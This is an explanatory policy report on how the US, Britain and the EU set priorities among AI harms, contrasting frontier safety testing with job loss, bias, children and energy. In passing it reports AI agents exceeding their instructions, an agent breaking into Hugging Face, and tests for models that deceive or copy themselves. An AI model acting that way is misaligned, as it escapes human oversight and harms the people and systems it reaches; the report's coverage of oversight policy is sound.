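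| Workers | Principles for employers | 180 days | Voluntary guidance | Published |
| Civil rights | Guidance on discrimination in federal contractors' hiring | 365 days | Guidance on existing law | Published |
| Civil rights | Guidance on screening tenants with AI | 180 days | Guidance on existing law | Published |
| Civil rights | Attorney General's report on AI in criminal justice | 365 days | Report | Finished |
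| Consumers | Programme to record clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days | Government programme | Set up |
| Consumers | Independent regulators consider acting against fraud and bias | None | Encouragement | One regulator approved a rule on home valuations |

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 150 requirements in the order. Its *By the Numbers* (2023) found that 90% of those in the safety section had fixed deadlines, compared with 64% in the civil-rights section and 50% in the workers section. The same researchers had found earlier that agencies verifiably carry out tasks with deadlines much more often than tasks without them.

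These percentages exaggerate the gap. The workers section is short, so a few minor tasks without dates lower its share. Its three main tasks were all due in 180 days, sooner than the 270 days allowed for the guidance on testing models. The work on jobs was not scheduled later than the work on national security, but it produced only advice and analysis.

The other slower harms received less attention. Biden told the Energy Department to report on how AI could improve the electricity grid, and a later White House task force coordinated the building of data centres with economic, security and environmental goals. For children, the clearest results were guidance for schools and voluntary promises from AI developers to curb AI-made images of sexual abuse.

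### The 2024 memorandum

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024, 12 days before the election. It shows more directly than the order how seriously officials took fast progress in AI. Officials wrote that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating". The AI Safety Institute was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities, which is close to recursive self-improvement.

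The memorandum bound agencies, not companies. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models before release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to build tests for nuclear and radiological risks, after which it had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Intelligence officials also had to look for ways foreign states could steal AI secrets or disrupt the supply of chips.

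Biden also gave his economists two tasks in this document, but neither dealt with people who might lose their jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers, which had written the labour-market report, was to study the supply of AI talent. The National Economic Council was to assess the competitive strength of American AI companies and recommend policies to protect it. The White House chief of staff's office was to help speed up permits for data centres and power lines, in keeping with climate goals.

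Almost all of this work was due after Biden left office. A 90-day review of how well intelligence agencies identified foreign threats to American AI was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. The cyber and nuclear tests were due in February, and the AI Safety Institute's new guidance in April. If Buchanan's timeline was right, these capabilities would have been ready a year or more before they were most needed, provided that the next president continued the work.

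### What agencies had finished

In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due in the order's first year, more than 100 in all. Companies had reported their tests, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The AI Safety Institute had begun testing major models before release under agreements with two developers. The Energy Department had already tested models for nuclear risk.

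Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* found public evidence for 11 of the 21 tasks that the White House had declared complete by day 90, and for 49 of 69 by day 180. The other tasks may still have been done, since agencies had security reasons to keep some work private and did not have to publish their reports to the president.

At least one task concerning workers seems to have been completed late. On 29 April 2024, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that all the 180-day tasks were complete and on schedule. The order required the Labor Department to publish its principles for employers by then, but *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024), the White House document that presented them, is dated 16 May. The delay of under three weeks did little harm, since the principles were voluntary.

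### Why companies had to report on safety but not on jobs

A short timeline does not explain the difference by itself, because it makes job loss more urgent as well as catastrophic risk.

Legal limits explain much of the difference between Biden's actions on AI safety and on jobs. A president cannot create wage insurance or a new unemployment benefit by order, and Biden implicitly conceded this when he asked the Labor Department for "potential legislative measures". He could use the Defense Production Act for safety, and emergency economic powers for reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The administration did not reserve its binding powers for catastrophic risk, since agencies also made binding rules against some present harms where Congress had already given them the authority. The Department of Health and Human Services used a section of the Affordable Care Act to require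 hospitals and other health providers to look for discrimination in the AI tools they use for care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau approved its rule on home valuations.

According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, agency leaders held from the start of Biden's term that existing rights and protections applied to AI. Relying on existing law works for unpaid hours or a biased hiring tool, which were already illegal, but it does much less for workers whose employers lawfully replace them with software.

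The federal government is the largest buyer in the American economy, and Biden used that position to influence how contractors hire. He could also have asked them to disclose when they replaced staff with AI. Companies could have challenged such a rule in court, and it would not have protected anyone directly, but it would have let the government collect information about jobs, much as it was doing for dangerous models.

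His Council of Economic Advisers lacked that information. Its *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that researchers often cannot measure directly who is using a technology. The council had to infer exposure from a government database that describes what each occupation involves. Of 41 kinds of work activity, it judged 16 highly exposed to AI. It then looked for occupations that depended on those activities but required them only at a low level of difficulty, on the theory that AI would replace people in simple tasks and assist them in hard ones. About 10% of workers were in such jobs, according to Axios' *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024).

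These occupations were already growing more slowly than exposed jobs with harder tasks. The council could not tell whether AI or older computer technology was responsible, and it wrote of "vast uncertainty" about how AI would affect the economy. The payroll data of 2026 fit poorly with the council's theory that people doing complex work might benefit most, because they show the gap opening among young people in exposed white-collar occupations such as programming.

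That uncertainty is a fair reason not to design a large retraining programme, since officials would not know whom to retrain, but it does little to justify not collecting data. Nobody knew in 2023 how dangerous frontier models would become either, and the administration responded by requiring companies to report on them.

The capabilities of existing security agencies only partly explain why the administration did more about national security risks than about job loss. The Energy Department could test models quickly because it already had nuclear scientists and classified laboratories, but the Labor Department also had staff and long experience with unemployment. When no agency was equipped to test frontier models for a wide range of dangers, the administration created the AI Safety Institute, but it created no similar body to track or prepare for job loss.

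The remaining possibility is that officials thought jobs mattered less or could wait. The new institute and the economists' assignments on talent and competitiveness both suggest this. But Biden wrote in the order that AI should not "cause harmful labor-force disruptions", and unemployment policy would not normally appear in a national security memorandum. Neither document ranks the two problems. The best reading is that the law ruled out most of the expensive measures for workers, and that officials put less effort into finding cheap measures for workers than for security.

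### What survived Trump's first week

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A further order, published at the end of that month (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

The revocation removed the basis for requiring developers to report to the government. The Commerce Department had proposed its rule for quarterly reports only in September 2024 and had not finalised it when Biden left office. A White House policy that required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and add safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety is also gone, according to Stanford HAI. The Labor Department's principles had never bound employers, so revoking them removed no obligations.

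Agencies' final rules under acts of Congress, such as those on health care and home valuations, did not lapse with the order, because a later administration has to go through a formal process to repeal them. The AI Safety Institute also survived, although the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI policies, lists the 2023 order as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*) and the 2024 memorandum as enacted (*National Security Memorandum on AI*). The "enacted" label does not show whether agencies still carry out the tests that Biden assigned to them.

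## Britain, 2023–2026: what the government's AI institute was told to study

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded a state body to test frontier models, then called the AI Safety Institute. It has since worked under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. It has never been a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Ministers have mainly had to choose which harms its researchers should study.

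### Why the Bletchley summit centred on frontier risks

Sunak launched the institute at the first international AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park. His officials limited the summit to two risks: misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack that AI had made easier, and loss of control over advanced systems.

UK officials explained this choice in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), their introduction to the event. They thought governments needed to talk urgently because models many times more powerful might soon appear, and even developers struggled to predict what those models would be able to do. Officials also wanted to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. They acknowledged wider risks, including "misinformation, bias and discrimination and the potential for mass automation", but thought these were best handled by national policies and by bodies such as the OECD and the Council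 of Europe.

Avoiding duplication only makes sense if somebody else is doing the work, and British officials pointed to a policy paper on AI regulation and to "wider work across government". Mass automation had nothing comparable to the £100 million team working on frontier risks. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

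According to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, a House of Lords committee thought the government exaggerated AI's threat to human existence. It wanted more attention to near-term security risks such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation, and worried that too much caution would make Britain miss an AI "goldrush". When ministers changed the institute's remit in 2025, the new remit looked much closer to the committee's priorities than to the unions'.

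### The institute's first remit

The institute's remit was wider than the summit's agenda. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised research on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", that humanity might lose control of AI completely.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the details in a policy paper. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early tests:

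- abilities that could help criminals or hostile states, for example in hacking, biology or disinformation
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination
- how well a model's safeguards hold up against attack
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying itself

Under the last heading, researchers might also track whether AI could help create more powerful AI, which means officials were already thinking about recursive self-improvement in 2023.

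The list did not include jobs or the energy used by data centres. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, but her department did not ask the institute to measure this.

The institute depended on companies' voluntary promises of access to their models, and DSIT ruled out giving it any role in decisions about releasing them. The £100 million had gone to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute. DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030 if the institute still needed it. The institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it had over a hundred technical experts.

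### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

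The institute also gained a criminal-misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team studies, among other things, how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children and how to prevent it. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images.

| Harm | November 2023 remit | February 2025 announcement and letter |
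|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber attacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Included |
| Job loss | Not included | Not mentioned |
| Data-centre energy | Not included | Not mentioned |

Loss of control appears in the last column because of a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. He said his own department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely. Neither is an obvious substitute for testing frontier models before release.

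Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". He also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named bias and discrimination. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. If he was right, researchers may have spent little time on bias before Kyle dropped it.

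The change kept children in the remit, but as victims of crime. Child sexual abuse images fit a security institute's work because making them is illegal and the Home Office pursues the people who do it. A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened to their son, fits much better under the 2023 heading of psychological harm. Kyle did not say what would happen to that work.

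A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, and said that somebody still needed to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The government did drop bias when it renamed the institute, but it did not move effort away from jobs or the environment, because neither had ever been among the institute's listed tests.

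### What ministers expected, and when

In 2023 Sunak's government called losing control of AI very unlikely and gave no date for it. Kyle took AGI seriously. In September 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, an MP reminded Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, that he had warned about losing control of AGI. But when people asked Kyle how AI would affect their jobs, he mostly talked about how little anyone could foresee. He told PoliticsHome that nobody building frontier models could say what their technology would be able to do in three months' time.

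Peers disagreed in early 2026 about how far to regulate AI. In January Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, pressed the government over its promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February a minister told the Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months for dangers such as deception and models that copy themselves. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, replied that he had always welcomed the government's "proportionate approach" to regulating AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

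By the autumn, ministers were talking about AI very differently. In September, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had beaten that trend. The statement followed a summer in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including during one of the institute's own tests. In October, Narayan (2026) spoke in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

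Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter to him from the institute, which judged that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Its experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

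These warnings came more than 18 months after Kyle had dropped bias from the institute's remit, so a belief that AGI was imminent probably does not explain that decision. The reasons he gave Onwurah were that models had become steadily better at tasks relevant to national security and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. In the announcement, the government added that an institute focused on security would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to use it. At the same time, it published an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

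### Jobs, children and energy elsewhere in government

Other parts of government dealt with the slower harms. In January 2025, Kyle said in PoliticsHome's *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak* that it was "very hard" to see more than a year or 18 months ahead which industries or regions AI would disrupt. His department was working on the problem with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, and he promised to "take communities with us". In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), Kendall made helping people through the changes part of her mission.

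A year after Kyle's interview, the government published an assessment of AI's abilities and their effect on the British labour market. In July 2026 three ministers, including Narayan, answered questions for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). In an October speech, Narayan promised "never" to leave working people to bear the cost of AI, but he gave no budget for this in that part of the speech. His September statement, by contrast, had put £115 million into two new programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

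Ministers used the law most readily to protect children. In September 2025, Kendall tightened the rules to make social media companies prevent self-harm material from appearing as well as remove it. In February 2026, Starmer's government said it would close a gap in the Online Safety Act by requiring all AI chatbot providers to deal with illegal content. Narayan banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and announced a social media ban for under-16s. These measures mainly target harmful material and the companies that spread it, and ministers did not need to forecast what frontier models would do to adopt them.

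The government gave the issue of data-centre energy to an AI Energy Council, which Kyle set up in January 2025 and co-chaired with Ed Miliband, the energy secretary. Kyle called the energy needs of data centres a "huge challenge" but saw "only opportunity" in building them. The government planned to put its AI investment zones in places with surplus power, which could ease the strain on the grid. He said the council was meant to "bring the voice of AI" into decisions about energy. Its purpose was therefore at least as much to get power to data centres as to limit their environmental impact.

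### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits shifted their focus away from catastrophic risk faster than the institute did. At Bletchley, governments including the United States and China agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, participating countries committed to developing public testing and safety research, and companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models.

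Britain and South Korea hosted the next meeting in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the series' most specific promise on catastrophic risk. But the hosts also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda.

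France dropped "safety" from the title when it held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against too much regulation. Other participants wanted more attention to present harms and to poorer countries' access to AI, and the final declaration covered work, energy use and inclusion.

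The people who wanted less talk of catastrophe did not agree about what should replace it. Vance refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but for a different reason. Starmer's government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. He may also have hoped to please Washington by dropping the word "safety", though he did not give that as a reason.

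India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Of its seven themes, most were about spreading AI's benefits, such as skills, science and access to computing power, and one was safe and trusted AI. India's government has good reason to prefer this agenda, because the country has hundreds of millions of people who could gain from AI and no frontier AI company to regulate.

The international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley kept a place for catastrophic risk in the summit series. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and the British institute served as its secretariat. Kyle cited the 2025 edition when he told Onwurah that models themselves might become dangerous.

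Burnham now wants to put control of AI at the top of the agenda at a different forum, the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his proposed "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and the public could be confident that AI does good. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

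### A frontier AI bill that has not come

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By September 2025 it was under growing criticism for failing to deliver them, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. A year later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the right approach.

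Narayan then argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he reasoned that the country lacks the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. These constraints also would not stop somebody from training a dangerous model abroad and selling it in Britain.

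Four days after Breese's article, the government made a more limited offer in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with AI that evades human oversight, and would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly covers essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and the data centres and IT firms that support them.

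MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. The government has no legal power to gain access to a model, make developers report incidents or halt a release. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that companies can refuse to cooperate. It called for targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights for people affected by AI.

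Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on frontier AI on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the newest models and opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Days before Reynolds rejected the law, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for independent tests before release to become the norm.

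Reynolds is probably right that a British law could not slow AI development in California or China. His argument is weaker against rules for products sold in Britain, which the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set. A company might delay a British launch if a regulator could block it, but it seems less likely to leave the market over a requirement to report incidents or allow tests that it already permits voluntarily.

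The government has been more willing to spend money than to regulate developers. The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and Burnham is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The Prime Minister's Office gave a single figure for all three, so the institute's share is unclear.

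## The European Union, 2025–2026: which rules kept their dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law for the companies that build frontier models, which Britain's government has declined to pass. The Act also covers much simpler AI that employers, schools and banks use to make decisions about people. Under the original timetable, regulators could start enforcing both sets of rules on 2 August 2026. A few weeks before then, lawmakers postponed the rules on employers, schools and banks by 16 months and left the frontier-model rules unchanged.

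### Two sets of duties

The rules on general-purpose AI cover models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Every developer must document its models and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, which in EU law means a large-scale risk specific to those models. The term is much wider than catastrophic risk because it includes harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model counts as one of the most capable by default if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

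The other set covers "high-risk" uses of AI. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that sell such systems must manage the risks, check their data for bias and make sure a person can oversee the results. Similar duties apply to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

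The table compares the original dates with those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the "digital omnibus".

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | Unchanged |
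| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

### The four risks in the code of practice

The Act leaves open how a developer should assess systemic risk, so the Commission had 13 independent experts write a voluntary code. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Developers can comply in other ways, but the Commission promised that for signatories it would focus on checking whether they followed the code.

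The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure
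- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also draw up their own list of other possible risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They then decide which of these are systemic. A company that reasonably concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination need not assess that risk further, but it cannot drop any of the four named risks on the same grounds.

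The criteria for identifying systemic risks make it harder for many present harms to qualify. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so discrimination in hiring is harder to include because simple CV filters can cause it too. Companies also consider whether a risk could develop faster than anyone could respond, whether the damage would be irreversible, and whether a few people could cause it. People who prioritise catastrophic risk give similar reasons for their position.

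Once a company has identified a risk, it works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff.

For most of these risks, signatories define tiers of danger and must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the estimates unredacted. These timelines for particular dangers are more useful to a regulator than a date for AGI, though they come from companies with an interest in the answer.

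Present harms matter more in the code once they have happened. A signatory must report within two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage. It has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious damage to someone's mental or physical health, to fundamental rights or to the environment. If a chatbot made by a signatory contributed to a suicide, the company would have to report it even if it had never classed mental health as a systemic risk.

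### How the list narrowed

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that lawmakers had never meant assessing such risks to be optional.

Researchers had also read the Act more broadly at first. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures against four kinds of systemic risk taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination and bias. Only weapons became one of the code's four risks in much the same form. Parts of the first two are covered under cyber offence and manipulation, but discrimination is not covered.

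The drafters also reduced the number of commitments for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16, and the final safety chapter has ten. The third draft also dropped the numerical performance indicators planned earlier. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology companies and their customers pressed for a delay in enforcing the Act, which the Commission refused at that point.

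Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. California passed its own frontier AI law in the same year, after the EU code.

### Jobs, children and energy in the Act

The Act regulates how employers use AI on workers, but not whether they replace workers with it. It has banned software that reads employees' emotions since February 2025, with narrow exceptions, and the high-risk rules will cover tools that recruit or manage staff. An employer that replaces its whole support team with a chatbot breaks neither rule. The closest the code comes to covering job loss is "economic security", a risk that companies need only consider. Postponing the high-risk rules therefore delayed protection against unfair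 hiring but took nothing from people who lose their jobs to AI, because the Act had offered them very little.

Environmental protection is among the Act's stated aims, but few of the Act's duties concern the environment. Developers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy use, and signatories of the code must consider environmental harm as a possible systemic risk. Neither duty limits how much electricity or water a data centre uses, or determines who pays for a new power line.

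Children get more direct protection. The Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in harmful ways. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. But this disclosure would probably do little for a teenager who already knows he is confiding in a machine.

### What the omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. Under this plan, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 in March 2026 for a position that replaced this with fixed dates so that companies could plan.

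They also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X, which users had used to make sexualised images of real people. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" when the two sides reached a deal on 7 May.

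The ban covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps built for undressing people in photographs, and also to any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images if the company has not installed reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images. Since July 2025, the code of practice had listed both kinds of image among the risks that companies need only consider.

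Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and national governments approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It also weakened some duties permanently. Employers that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The law also moved machinery from the Act's direct requirements to separate product rules.

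The postponement will contribute to unfair hiring decisions even after December 2027. A company that puts hiring software on the market before then can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. The original Act had a similar exemption, so the omnibus in effect extended it to another 16 months' worth of products.

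### Enforcement for frontier models begins

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers, obtain access to their models and order them to reduce risks. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) referred to recent public concern about cybersecurity and "AI acting outside human control". But an association of small technology companies told Soares that Europe had responded to the break-in with silence.

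The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, thought the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological weapons and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a "warning shot".

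Enforcement may also provoke a political backlash. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission kept the August date anyway, but fining OpenAI would be harder.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had spoken about catastrophic risk well before the omnibus. In her annual address in September 2023, she cited a warning by AI developers and researchers about the risk of human extinction (ANSA, 2023). Two months later at Bletchley Park, she said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason, and noted that some people expected this within five years (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023).

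By May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen was much more definite. The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes her speech to a budget conference on 20 May. She said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." She concluded that the next budget would have to respond quickly to events. In that passage she did not call for stricter rules on frontier models or for help for workers.

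In November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their letter, which peberanek (2025) reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, followed a long effort to make the Commission disclose its evidence. They understood from the disclosure that she had relied on Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They dismissed these men's forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argued that the Commission had built the same speculation into its plan for investing in AI.

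The scientists were right that a budget should not be based on the claims of three executives who sell AI or the chips it runs on. Their confidence that the forecast was wrong now looks less justified. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly, but according to Todd's review, company leaders had overestimated recent progress only slightly.

Ursula von der Leyen's Commission proposed the omnibus nine days after the scientists published their letter. Believing that AI was close to human reasoning would have been an odd reason to postpone the high-risk rules, because employers and banks would presumably let more capable AI make more of their decisions.

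### Why only one date moved

Lawmakers blamed missing technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out what "appropriate" data or oversight means, and a regulator may disagree. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, the Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules.

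The rules on frontier models did not depend on national regulators or technical standards. A single office in Brussels, the AI Office, enforces them, and the code of practice already described how to comply. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

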